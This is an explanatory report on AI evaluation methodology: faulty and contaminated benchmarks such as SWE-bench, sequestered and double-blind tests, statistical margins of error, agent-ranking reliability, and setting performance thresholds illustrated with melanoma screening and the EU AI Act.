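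Rabanser and colleagues ran their own agents on both versions. All of the agents were considerably more accurate on the 26 sound tasks. Their stated confidence also matched their results much better, because an agent that solves a task and is sure of it looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong. But the agents did not reliably become more consistent from run to run, so the faulty tasks had not been making consistent agents look inconsistent.

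SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard test of programming ability, had been checked much more thoroughly. It contains 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a bug report and the code, and solves the problem if its fix passes automatic tests that it can't see. OpenAI built the set in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 problems and discarding the bad ones.

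In February 2026, OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Verified in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. At least six engineers had reviewed each of the 138 problems that o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious faults in 59.4%, or about 82 problems. Most of these had tests so narrow that they rejected correct repairs. One required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the bug report. Others had tests that were too wide, such as one that checked for repairs to three bugs when the description covered only one.

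Even if every problem outside the audit is sound, the 82 faulty ones make up 16% of the set. *SWE-bench Verified*, a page by Epoch AI, a research group that runs the test itself, gives an earlier estimate of 5–10% and now labels the benchmark "Flawed". If nobody could pass the 82 fairly, the highest fair score would be about 84%. The best models had already reached 80.9%, which left almost no room to measure progress.

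OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited that as well. It retracted the recommendation five months after making it, estimating in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken. An automatic filter first flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents, with a researcher checking their work, judged 200 of these broken, and a separate group of engineers judged 249 broken. Neither group reviewed the tasks that the filter hadn't flagged, so the true number could be higher.

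OpenAI's own models compete on these tests, so it is not a neutral judge. However, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of the whole set posted on the forum LessWrong, found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. That is lower than OpenAI's figure but still far too high for comparing models whose scores differ by a few points.

The best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro was 80.3%, which is higher than a model could reach if it failed every broken task. Some of the broken tasks have tests so loose that incomplete fixes pass. A model may also pass an unfair test by guessing what the test's author wanted, or by having seen the answer.

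Removing bad items does not always change a score much. Epoch AI leaves out 16 SWE-bench Verified problems that don't run reliably on its computers, and calculates that this would lower one model's published score from 59.9% to 59.8%. The effect depends on how many items are removed and whether models were passing them.

### Contamination

Contamination occurs when test items or answers leak into training data, and public benchmarks are the most exposed to it. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites one study that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in roughly half of 31 models, and another that found contamination raises scores more in larger models.

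OpenAI noticed the problem when GPT-5.2 solved 31 of the SWE-bench Verified problems that the company's auditors considered almost impossible. The test has 500 problems, so those 31 account for about six percentage points of the score. In one case, the hidden tests required a setting called `edit_only`, which the bug report did not clearly specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned the setting and roughly which version of the software had introduced it.

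OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem to see what they could recall. All three reproduced some original repairs or problem descriptions, and Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. This shows that the models had seen some of the material, but not how much this exposure raised their scores. OpenAI published examples without a count, and a model that remembers a repair might have been able to work it out anyway.

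Even a private test can leak the first time someone uses it. Most companies let outsiders use their models only through the company's own servers, so the evaluator has to send the questions there. The company may promise not to store them, but the evaluator usually can't check, and even an honest company can accidentally include them in later training data.

### NIST's sequestered tests

In July 2026 NIST launched the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), the programme of blind tests mentioned earlier. Organisations give NIST unpublished data and a task, developers submit models, and NIST runs the tests in a closed environment. NIST (2026) plans to publish the scores with measures of uncertainty and hopes eventually to offer hundreds of tests. At launch AITE had three tests, on quantum dots, genomics and video, and results from one model.

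AITE protects the data from the developers and gives all models the same questions and scoring. Data providers and developers both have to trust NIST with what they hand over. Participation is voluntary, so a developer who expects a poor result can stay away.

Keeping test questions secret also doesn't prevent a developer from testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best, whose score is usually due partly to luck. Trask and colleagues cite a company that tried 27 private versions on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, and then published the top scorer.

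Keeping a test set secret does not make it representative either. NIST's *FAQs* warn against expecting similar performance on new data and tasks, because AITE still has so few datasets and tasks. A hospital could not use a model's good result on genomics data to predict how well the model will sort photographs of moles.

### Google DeepMind's double-blind evaluations

AITE requires a developer to send its model outside the company. In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a way to avoid this (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). "Double-blind" here means that the evaluator can't see the model's weights (its internal parameters) and the developer can't see the questions.

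The test runs in a secure enclave, a part of a computer whose chips encrypt everything in memory so that even the machine's owner cannot read it. Before sending anything, each side requests a signed fingerprint of the software the enclave is running and compares it with the fingerprint of the software they agreed on. A changed program would have a different fingerprint. If the fingerprints match, one side sends the weights and the other sends the questions. Both approve the code, and the enclave runs the test, releases the results, then shuts down.

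A non-profit evaluator called AVERI used this method to test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models, on safety questions that no model had ever processed. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own questions. The new trial was the first to protect real secrets on both sides. An earlier trial in 2024 used GPT-2, an old public model, and five public questions, so neither side had secrets to protect.

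The protection was incomplete. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that some of Google's code was proprietary and that AVERI could not inspect all of it. An enclave is supposed to be safe unless the cloud provider and the chip maker work together to break it. In this trial, Google was the cloud provider, owned the model, and ran the service that verified the fingerprint. AVERI knew about the uninspected code and accepted the arrangement, but it still relied partly on Google for protection against Google. A different cloud provider and an outside verification service would make the guarantee much stronger.

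The method also doesn't improve the quality of the questions. AVERI's questions came from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons, which cautions that experts wrote all of the prompts and that "they are not real prompts". Mistakes are also harder to find in a secret test. OpenAI's engineers and the LessWrong author could find the faults in SWE-Bench Pro because anyone can read its public tasks, but checking a hidden answer key requires an independent auditor whom the evaluator trusts to see it.

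## Computing the score and its margin of error

Even a test set with representative cases and correct labels contains only a sample of the cases a system will handle. In the screening example, System B found 18 of the 20 melanomas. In another 10,000 people with 20 melanomas among them, it might have found 16 or all 20. So 90% is only an estimate of its recall, the share of melanomas it flags. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) treats benchmark questions the same way, as a random draw from a much larger imaginary population of questions, because evaluators care more about the underlying skill than the particular questions.

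### The standard error and the Wilson interval

Suppose a system has an unknown probability p of being right on each case. Score a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A single result then has a mean of p and a variance of p(1 − p). If the n cases are independent, their variances add up, so the number of right answers has a variance of np(1 − p). Dividing that number by n to get the score divides the variance by n²:

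variance of the score = p(1 − p) / n

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The standard error is roughly how far the score typically lies from p. Halving it takes four times as many cases. Since nobody knows p, evaluators usually estimate the standard error by using the observed score in place of p. They then go 1.96 standard errors to either side of the score to get a 95% confidence interval. The 95% describes the method. If many evaluators each drew their own sample and calculated an interval, about 95% of the intervals should contain p.

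System B's accuracy of 95.0% comes from 10,000 cases, so its standard error is only 0.2 percentage points and its interval runs from 94.5% to 95.4%. But its recall is computed from only the 20 people who have melanoma, so the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 20), or 6.7 percentage points. The interval runs from 77% to 103%, which is impossible because recall can't exceed 100%. If System B had found all 20 melanomas, the formula would give a standard error of zero, even though 20 cases can't prove that it never misses one.

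Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested this formula on simulated test sets whose true accuracy they knew. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies the formula for large samples. Even with 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Miller recommends the formula for evaluations with many questions, so the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Bowyer and colleagues argue that it's hard to know in advance how many questions are enough, and that better methods are just as easy to use.

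One of these is the Wilson interval. The usual formula calculates the standard error from the observed score. The Wilson interval instead contains every value of p that would put the observed score within 1.96 of its own standard errors:

|score − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation, and its two solutions are the ends of the interval. With z = 1.96, they are:

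(score + z²/2n ± z × √(score × (1 − score)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 18 out of 20, the interval runs from 70% to 97%. If the true recall were 69.9%, the lower end before rounding, the standard error would be 10.3 points. Adding 1.96 standard errors, or 20.1 points, to 69.9% gives the observed recall of 90%.

After 10,000 test cases, the health service knows only that System B probably misses between 3% and 30% of melanomas. To narrow the margin to about 5 points either way, it would need roughly 140 melanomas. In the clinic's first trial, 8 right out of 10 gives an interval from 49% to 94%.

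Neither formula works for the F1 score because it isn't a simple average of results. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method instead. The evaluator starts by assuming that all combinations of the four outcome rates are equally likely, updates that assumption with the observed counts, and draws thousands of combinations from the updated distribution. Computing the F1 score of each combination gives a range of plausible scores.

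### When a test finds no failures

Some failures are so rare that a test may not contain any. If a program's true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, a guide for small trials of new treatments, take as the upper bound the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

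(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. If System B had found all 20 melanomas, its miss rate could still be as high as 14% (the shortcut gives 15%). Supporting a claim that a failure rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials with no failures, or about 4,700 with one failure.

A good program can easily fail such a test. With a true failure rate of 0.05%, half the limit, it would get through 3,000 trials without a failure only 22% of the time. A failure in the test is therefore weak evidence that the program exceeds the limit.

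*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* says that drug regulators require the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a clinical trial, and that the rule also applies to subgroups. If only 100 of the 3,000 trials involved dark skin, the upper bound for dark skin is 3%, however well the program did on the rest.

The rule also assumes that the evaluator notices every failure. If an AI model grades the outputs and catches only 40% of the bad ones, like the grader of medical advice described earlier, then 3,000 trials without a reported failure support only the claim that the failure rate is below 0.25%. A grader that wrongly rejects 1% of good outputs would report about 30 failures in those trials even if there were none. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) sets out a test for whether a model's true failure rate exceeds a chosen limit when the grader makes both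 kinds of error.

### Comparing two systems on the same cases

Suppose the health service collects 200 melanomas to choose between System B, which finds 180 of them (90%), and System D, which finds 170 (85%). If each maker had used its own 200 melanomas, the standard error of the difference would combine both standard errors:

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 200 + 0.85 × 0.15 / 200) = 3.3 points

The interval for System B's lead would run from −1.5 to 11.5 points, so System D might actually be better. But if both systems examined the same 200 melanomas, the service can compare them case by case:

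| | D finds it | D misses it |
|---|---|---|
| B finds it | 168 | 12 |
| B misses it | 2 | 18 |

Subtracting D's result from B's for each melanoma gives +1 for 12 melanomas, −1 for 2 and 0 for the other 186. The average difference is still 5 points, but the variance is only 14/200 − 0.05², or 0.0675, which gives a standard error of √(0.0675 / 200), or 1.8 points. The interval for System B's lead is now 1.4 to 8.6 points, so B is very probably better than D.

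The interval is narrower because some melanomas are hard for both systems, and that shared difficulty cancels out in the subtraction. Miller calls this a "free" gain in precision because it needs no further testing. But the calculation requires both systems' results on every case, so two published percentages are not enough.

Language models add another source of chance because they can answer the same question differently each time. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this "prediction noise" and uses "data noise" for the chance in which questions a test includes. HumanEval, a programming test, has 164 problems. For two models that each solve about half of them, Wang calculates that a lead must reach 11 points to be statistically significant if the comparison ignores which problems each model solved. Comparing the models problem by problem lowers this to 8 points,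 and averaging many answers per problem as well lowers it to between 2 and 4.

Averaging repeated answers reduces only the prediction noise. In an example by Miller with questions whose difficulty is evenly spread, a second answer to each question cuts the variance of a model's score by a third, and an unlimited number of answers cuts it by only two-thirds. Evaluators can also remove prediction noise by making the model always give its most probable answer, but Miller advises against this because it changes the behaviour under test. In another of his examples, it triples the part of the variance that repeated answers can't reduce.

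### Cases that are not independent

The formulas so far assume that every case adds independent information. Five photographs of the same mole don't, because a program that misjudges one will probably misjudges the others. If each group contains m cases and the results within a group have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the score grows by a factor that statisticians call the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

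With 100 photographs of 20 melanomas, five of each, and a correlation of 0.75, the design effect is 4, so the photographs give only as much information as 25 independent ones.

In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) repeatedly sampled 100 problems from GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems generated from templates, and scored a small open model on each sample. The scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the 100 problems came from only ten templates. The usual 95% interval was about as wide in both cases, so with ten templates it contained the right score only about half the time.

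The effect was much smaller on SWE-bench Verified, the programming test built from 12 software projects. Drawing 40 tasks from two projects instead of the whole set raised the standard deviation of the score from 7.1 to 9.0 points, so the 40 tasks gave a score about as precise as 26 random ones would.

When a test has many groups, an evaluator can estimate the correlation from the test's own results and widen the interval accordingly. Miller did this for a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and the standard error tripled. But the method fails when there are few groups. A test from a single software project contains no information about how projects differ, so Qiu estimates the correlation from other systems' earlier results.

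Using the same grader for every response causes a similar problem. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three AI models grade 141 responses to prompts from the safety benchmark AILuminate. The choice of grader accounted for 44% of the variance in the result, and the wording of the grading prompt for less than 0.5%. Adding responses doesn't reduce the grader's error, so the usual confidence interval narrows around a value that may be wrong. In Messing's applications to safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53–70% smaller than the corrected ones. Using three graders and three prompts would roughly halve the error in the safety test, at nine times the cost.

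### NIST AI 800-3

In February 2026 NIST published AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). It uses "benchmark accuracy" for accuracy on the fixed set of questions and "generalized accuracy" for accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, the two meanings mentioned earlier.

The best estimate of both may be the same number, but the intervals differ. Suppose a model answers each of n questions K times. Let W be the average variance between its answers to the same question, and B the variance between questions in its chance of being right. Then:

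variance for benchmark accuracy = W / (nK)

variance for generalized accuracy = B / n + W / (nK)

For example, suppose two models each score 80% on 100 questions. The first always solves the same 80 and always fails the other 20. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 80%, with no uncertainty, but its generalized accuracy has a margin of about 8 points, which repeated runs will not reduce. The second model has an 80% chance of solving each question. After one run, both of its accuracies have a margin of about 8 points, and after ten runs both margins fall to about 2.5.

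Benchmark accuracy is occasionally the right target. Wang's example is a driving theory test with public questions, where the aim is to know those particular answers. Most evaluators want to know more than that. Wang criticises those who run a model several times on the same questions and report only the spread between runs, because this leaves out the data noise.

The common method divides the standard deviation of the question scores by √n. According to NIST's *New Report*, its summary of AI 800-3, this gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but unnecessarily wide ones for benchmark accuracy. The choice between the two kinds of accuracy can change the conclusion of a comparison. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

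Keller and colleagues also propose estimating generalized accuracy with a generalized linear mixed model (GLMM), a method that is common in other fields but rare in AI evaluation. A simple version for benchmark results is:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = ability of the AI model − difficulty of the question

Here p is the chance of a right answer, and the left side is its log-odds. An AI model with an ability of 2 has an 88% chance of answering a question of difficulty 0 correctly and a 50% chance for one of difficulty 2. The statistical model is called "mixed" because it treats the abilities as fixed unknowns and the difficulties as random draws from a bell curve. The evaluator computes generalized accuracy by averaging p over the whole curve, including difficulties that no benchmark question has.

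A GLMM usually gives a narrower interval, but it relies on more assumptions. The simple version assumes that the questions are independent draws from the population of interest, that their difficulties follow a bell curve on the log-odds scale, and that a question harder for one AI model is harder for all of them. A benchmark that mixes trivial questions with nearly impossible ones would violate the second assumption, and the narrow interval could be wrong. NIST claims the advantage only for GLMMs that fit the data well, and notes that evaluators can check some of the assumptions.

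Keller and colleagues tried the method on simulated data and on results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. On GPQA-Diamond, the methods gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy, but the simple average had the widest intervals and the GLMM the narrowest. The GLMM also estimates how difficult each question is. Chemistry questions were especially hard for the 22 models. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the models, either because different questions are hard for people and for models or because the labels are wrong.

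The second benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard, contains many kinds of reasoning task. The models averaged about 83% both on word problems about a table of penguins and on judging whether logical arguments are valid. They were more consistent on each question in the penguin task than in the logic task, but their performance varied more between questions. An evaluator seeking a more precise score should therefore favour new questions for the penguin task and repeated runs for the logic task. On the third benchmark, Global-MMLU Lite, the same analysis showed differences between languages.

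### Ranking models and ranking complete agents

An AI agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, tracks its progress and turns its output into actions. A high place on a leaderboard may be due to either. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, fitted mixed-effects models to 29,923 agent runs from the nine benchmarks of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. The runs covered 54 language models and 13 scaffolds. The researchers wanted to know whether the rankings would hold up with other tasks and scaffolds, not whether one agent succeeds on every repeated run.

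Their measure, the generalizability coefficient, is the share of the variance in scores that reflects lasting differences between the things ranked:

coefficient = lasting variance / (lasting variance + error variance)

A coefficient of 1 means chance and test conditions don't affect the ranking, and 0 means they determine it entirely. The coefficient equals the squared correlation between the observed scores and the scores that would result from averaging over all tasks and scaffolds of the same kind.

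Across the nine benchmarks, the coefficient was between 0.935 and 0.994 for complete agents and between 0.148 and 0.841 for language models alone. Both ranges come from the same runs, but the scaffold is treated differently in each. A company that buys a complete agent also gets the scaffold, so it wants the score to include how well the scaffold and model work together. For someone who wants to know which model is best regardless of scaffold, a lucky match between the two is a source of error.

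For models tested on t tasks with s scaffolds each, the formula becomes:

coefficient = M / (M + T/t + S/s + R/(ts))

M is the variance from lasting differences between models. T measures how much their relative performance changes from task to task, S measures how much it changes from scaffold to scaffold, and R is the remaining variation. The formula omits any improvement that a scaffold gives every model equally, since that leaves the ranking unchanged.

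Suppose M = 1, T = 2, S = 1 and R = 3.3. With 50 tasks and two scaffolds, the coefficient is 0.64. Adding more tasks would shrink T/t and R/(ts) toward zero but leave S/s at 0.5, so the coefficient could not exceed 0.67. Testing six scaffolds on the same 50 tasks would raise it to 0.82.

The real benchmarks behave much like this. Hardy and colleagues estimate that even infinitely many similar tasks would raise the coefficient for models by at most 0.097. On Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, the coefficient would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153.

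These estimates are uncertain because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. On Online-Mind2Web, for example, the agreement between two scaffolds' rankings of the same models was 0.151, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.577. Even an excellent benchmark can have a low coefficient if the models are almost equally good, because M is then small and the models are hard to rank.

Spreading the same number of tasks over several benchmarks can help when the aim is to rank models on agent tasks in general. Hardy and colleagues project that this would raise the coefficient from about 0.44 with one benchmark to 0.75 with all nine. Using about 14 tasks per benchmark would reach 0.71 for roughly $8,100, compared with more than $47,000 for running everything. A company that only needs a web-browsing agent would gain little, since most of the added tasks would not involve browsing.

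A high coefficient also doesn't rule out a faulty answer key. One of the nine benchmarks is the airline part of τ-bench, which has many faulty tasks. If errors in the key consistently favour the same agents, the ranking will be stable but wrong.

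## Deciding what level of performance is good enough

The health service needs a threshold, meaning the lowest performance it will accept, to decide whether System B's recall of 90%, with an interval from 70% to 97%, is good enough to install it. It should write the threshold down before anyone runs the test, because someone who has already seen the score can easily find reasons to set the threshold just below it, at 85% for a score of 90% or at 80% for a score of 83%.

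Even with a fixed threshold, a program that isn't good enough is more likely to pass by luck if its maker can test several versions. If ten inadequate versions each have a 2.5% chance of passing and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or 22%. The written plan should therefore also fix the metric, the number of cases and the number of attempts. The service may have a good reason to change the threshold later, for instance if a new treatment makes a late diagnosis less dangerous, but it should then record the reason and test on new cases.

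### Choosing a comparator

An obvious threshold is the performance of people who already do the job, though Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that this doesn't specify which people to use for comparison. For example, dermatologists might find 85% of melanomas on average in photographs like the service's, while the best of them finds 95%.

The average dermatologist is a suitable standard for a service whose patients would otherwise see whichever dermatologist is free. The best dermatologist is a reasonable standard if patients could otherwise see that person, say at a specialist centre. A high standard may also be justified when one program replaces many doctors, because the program repeats the same mistake in every clinic. A single doctor's blind spot affects only her own patients, and a colleague may notice it.

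Test conditions also affect the threshold. In a clinic, dermatologists can touch a mole and ask the patient whether it has changed. A study that gives them only photographs may understate how well they do and so set the threshold too low.

It is sometimes fairer to compare an AI system with the whole existing procedure than with a doctor. If dermatologists find 85% of the melanomas they see, but one patient in five gives up waiting for an appointment, the procedure finds only 68%. A program that gives results immediately and has a recall of 75% would beat the procedure, though not the average dermatologist. But matching the procedure may not be enough. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that one could demand more of an AI system because its decisions are hard to contest and it may be biased.

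If nobody checks these people at present, the comparator is no system at all. Even then a program can do harm, because people it clears may ignore a mole that they would otherwise have shown to a doctor. Suppose half of the people with melanoma would have seen a doctor in time without screening, but only a fifth would do so after the program has cleared them. If the program's recall is r, the share of melanomas found in time is:

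r + 0.2 × (1 − r)

This is more than half only when r is above 37.5%, so a program with a recall of 30% would be worse than nothing.

The service could also set a tolerated rate of harm, such as three missed melanomas per 10,000 people screened. This suits a system that does something new or creates a danger of its own. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect this approach to involve more difficult value judgements, since someone has to decide explicitly which harms are acceptable. The rate also depends on how common the condition is. System B misses two melanomas when 20 of the 10,000 people have one, and would miss four if 40 did, even though it would be no worse at detecting them.

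### Replacing a specialist or assisting one

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues describe a hospital where dermatologists check high-risk patients every year, while everyone else gets a referral only if their general practitioner finds a suspicious mole. They argue that a program that replaces the yearly checks should do better than the dermatologists, but one that supplements the general practitioners' visits may not need to do as well.

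A small calculation shows how much the role matters. Suppose the average dermatologist wrongly suspects melanoma in 10% of healthy people, and her errors are independent of System B's:

| Arrangement | Melanomas found | Healthy people wrongly suspected |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatologist alone | 85% | 10% |
| System B alone | 90% | 5% |
| Dermatologist sees only the people System B flags | 76.5% | 0.5% |
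| Both check everyone, and either can raise the alarm | 98.5% | 14.5% |

System B meets a threshold of 85% by itself, but the two-step procedure, in which it decides who sees the dermatologist, does not, because both have to recognise the melanoma. Real figures would probably be less extreme, since some melanomas are hard for both. If the dermatologist misses every melanoma that System B misses, the two-step procedure finds 85% of melanomas, and the arrangement in which either can flag a melanoma finds 90%.

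The two-step procedure may still be the right choice, since the dermatologist sees about 5% of the people instead of all of them. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues accept that a triage tool may perform worse than the existing procedure if it directs scarce specialists to the patients most likely to need them.

A program that performs worse than a doctor can still help her. One with a recall of 60% would raise the dermatologist's recall from 85% to a combined 94% if their errors were independent. But if she looks less carefully because she expects the program to catch whatever she misses, her own recall might fall to 60%. Their combined recall would then be 84%, lower than hers was alone. When a system assists a doctor, the threshold should therefore apply to their combined performance.

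### A decision rule for uncertain scores

Suppose the health service requires a recall of at least 85%. A cautious rule is to accept a program only if the lower end of its 95% Wilson interval reaches that threshold. If System B finds 18 of 20 melanomas, it fails because the lower end is 70%. If it finds 180 of 200, its recall is still 90%, but the lower end is about 85.1%, so it just passes. With one more miss, the lower end would be 84.5% and System B would fail.

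At a base rate of 0.2%, the service would have to screen about 100,000 people to get those 200 melanomas, or use a test set enriched with melanoma patients.

The rule is equivalent to a pass mark somewhat above the threshold. For n melanomas, it is:

pass mark = 0.85 + 1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15 / n)

With 200 melanomas, the pass mark is about 90%. A program with a true recall of exactly 85% has roughly a 2.5% chance of reaching it. But one with a true recall of 90% reaches it only about 56% of the time, so the rule often rejects programs that are good enough. With 470 melanomas, the pass mark falls to 88.2%, and a program with a true recall of 90% passes about 90% of the time.

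Someone who wants the best expected outcome could object to the rule. System B detected 18 of 20 melanomas, so its true recall is more likely than not to be above 85%, and melanomas go untreated while the service collects more cases. This objection is strong if the alternative is no screening. It is weaker if System B would replace good dermatologists, because a service that has let them go can't easily reverse the decision.

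The dermatologists' 85% is also an estimate, and a fixed threshold ignores its uncertainty. It is better to have the program and the dermatologists examine the same melanomas and to calculate an interval for the program's recall minus the dermatologists'. For a program that replaces dermatologists, the service could require the lower end of the interval to be above zero. For a triage tool, it might tolerate a recall up to three percentage points worse and require the lower end to be above −3. Clinical trial researchers call this allowance a non-inferiority margin, and the service should set it in advance, like any other threshold.

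### Separate thresholds for metrics and groups

For false alarms, the rule uses the upper end of the interval. Suppose the dermatologists can cope if the program wrongly flags at most 6% of healthy people. System B flagged 500 of 9,980, an interval of 4.6% to 5.5%, so it passes. Passing on false alarms shouldn't make up for failing on recall, as it could if the service averaged the two. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score for the same reason. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still have an excellent average, so they treat safety as a separate hard constraint.

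If a system has to meet every threshold, adding thresholds doesn't help a bad system pass, but it makes a good one more likely to fail. Suppose a service tests a melanoma-detection program on 200 melanomas on light skin and 200 on dark skin, and requires the 95% confidence interval for recall to lie above 85% in each group. A program with a true recall of 90% in both groups would pass both tests only about 31% of the time.

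A program may be unable to meet the requirement for a small group because there are too few cases. The test set described earlier had only five melanomas on dark skin. Even if a program found all five, the lower end of the interval would be 57%. A perfect score meets the 85% requirement only with at least 22 melanomas. A program that fails for this reason may still work on dark skin, but the test was too small to show it. Until it has enough cases, the service could have a dermatologist check all dark-skinned patients.

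The same threshold may not be right for every group. Suppose a program's recall on dark skin is 80% and the dermatologists' is 70%. Requiring 85% for every group would deny patients with dark skin an improvement. If the rule instead limits the gap between groups, a maker can meet it by making the program worse on light skin. Basing each group's minimum on the care it currently gets seems better, provided the maker also publishes the gap.

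### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to have "an appropriate level of accuracy" throughout their lifecycle. High-risk systems include systems for certain listed uses, such as those in education and law enforcement, and systems in products that need an outside safety assessment under other EU laws. A melanoma program would probably belong to the second group, as a medical device.

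The Act does not set a numerical level of performance. The European Commission's *Recital 74* page, which reproduces part of the Act's introductory text, ties the appropriate level to the system's intended purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art". That level may therefore rise as competing systems improve.

"Accuracy" also has a wider meaning here than the share of correct outputs. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision* (2025) asks the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards for high-risk systems. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues explain that the request treats accuracy as a system's capability to do the task it was designed for, and distinguishes this from "statistical accuracy". On this reading, System A is not accurate because it finds no melanomas, even though it is right about 99.8% of people.

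Annex IV of the Act requires makers to justify their metrics and document accuracy for relevant groups. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, makers must also declare the metrics and accuracy levels in the instructions for use, so buyers see them. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues find no explicit duty to report different metrics separately, so a maker might try to publish only a combined figure such as the F1 score.

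These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A melanoma program already on the market by then would come under the rules only if its maker significantly changed the design. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The Commission may limit particular requirements where product laws already give equal protection.

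Late standards were one reason for the delay. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

The standard on accuracy is at an early stage, and its number has changed. In April 2026, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expected it to be prEN 18229-2, "Accuracy and robustness". By July, Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026) listed prEN 18229-2 as a draft on transparency. Accuracy is now covered in prEN 18229-4, and robustness in a further part. The *AI trustworthiness framework* page from DIN, the German standards body, gives 4 August 2026 as the start date of the accuracy project and lists no draft. DIN's entry for prEN 18229-2 still has the old title,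 although the summary below it describes transparency. The part on logging, CEN and CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), is further along and went out to their members for comment in May.

The future accuracy standard probably won't contain a minimum recall for melanoma. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* page describes the standard as covering terminology, requirements and guidance not specific to any sector. Portail Qualité also lists a draft on evaluating computer vision systems, which is closer to the melanoma program's task.

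### Four value judgements and the case for procedure

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues doubt that any standard can settle what level of performance is appropriate. They argue that every claim that a system is accurate enough depends on four choices, each partly a value judgement: which metric to use, how to balance several metrics, which cases to test on and where to set the threshold. They add that the threshold makes sense only given the other three.

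Two evaluators could document all four choices honestly and reach opposite verdicts on the same program. The verdicts still aren't arbitrary, because once the health service has settled the choices, whether 180 out of 200 passes is a matter of fact. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues conclude that uniform thresholds cannot work across uses as different as those the Act covers. Their conclusion is convincing for high-risk AI as a whole but less so for a single use, since a health regulator could hold a consultation and then set a minimum recall for programs that discharge patients without a doctor.

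They expect the European standards to focus on procedures for selecting metrics, measuring them and documenting the results. International standards already work this way. ISO/IEC TS 4213 (2022) defines methods for measuring how well a system sorts cases into classes but offers little guidance on how good the result should be. Portail Qualité lists a new ISO/IEC 4213 in development, which will also cover regression (predicting a quantity), clustering and recommendation.

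Procedural standards have advantages. A performance threshold in a standard would go out of date as systems improved, and makers might stop improving their systems once they reached it. Technical committees also have no obvious authority to decide how many false alarms are acceptable to avoid one missed cancer. A written justification at least gives a regulator or a patients' group something definite to dispute. Makers benefit too, because the law presumes that a system conforming to a harmonised standard meets the requirements that standard covers. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes this as legal certainty that supports innovation.

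The drawback is that the maker, who chooses the threshold, has a commercial interest in a low one. Someone still has to judge whether the accuracy threshold is suitable, and *Article 15*, a compliance guide from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, treats this as a contextual assessment, not a yes-or-no check. Outsiders also see little of how the standards are developed. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* called for more openness about this process.

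### Failure targets in aviation and process control

Engineers in some other fields set numerical targets. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. For SIL 4, the strictest safety level in industrial process control, they give a probability of dangerous failure below 1 in 100,000. TAID Working Group's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence (TAID)* (2025), a European list of properties for military AI, recommends using accuracy to measure a model's correctness and failure rates to measure its dependability, but sets no target for either.

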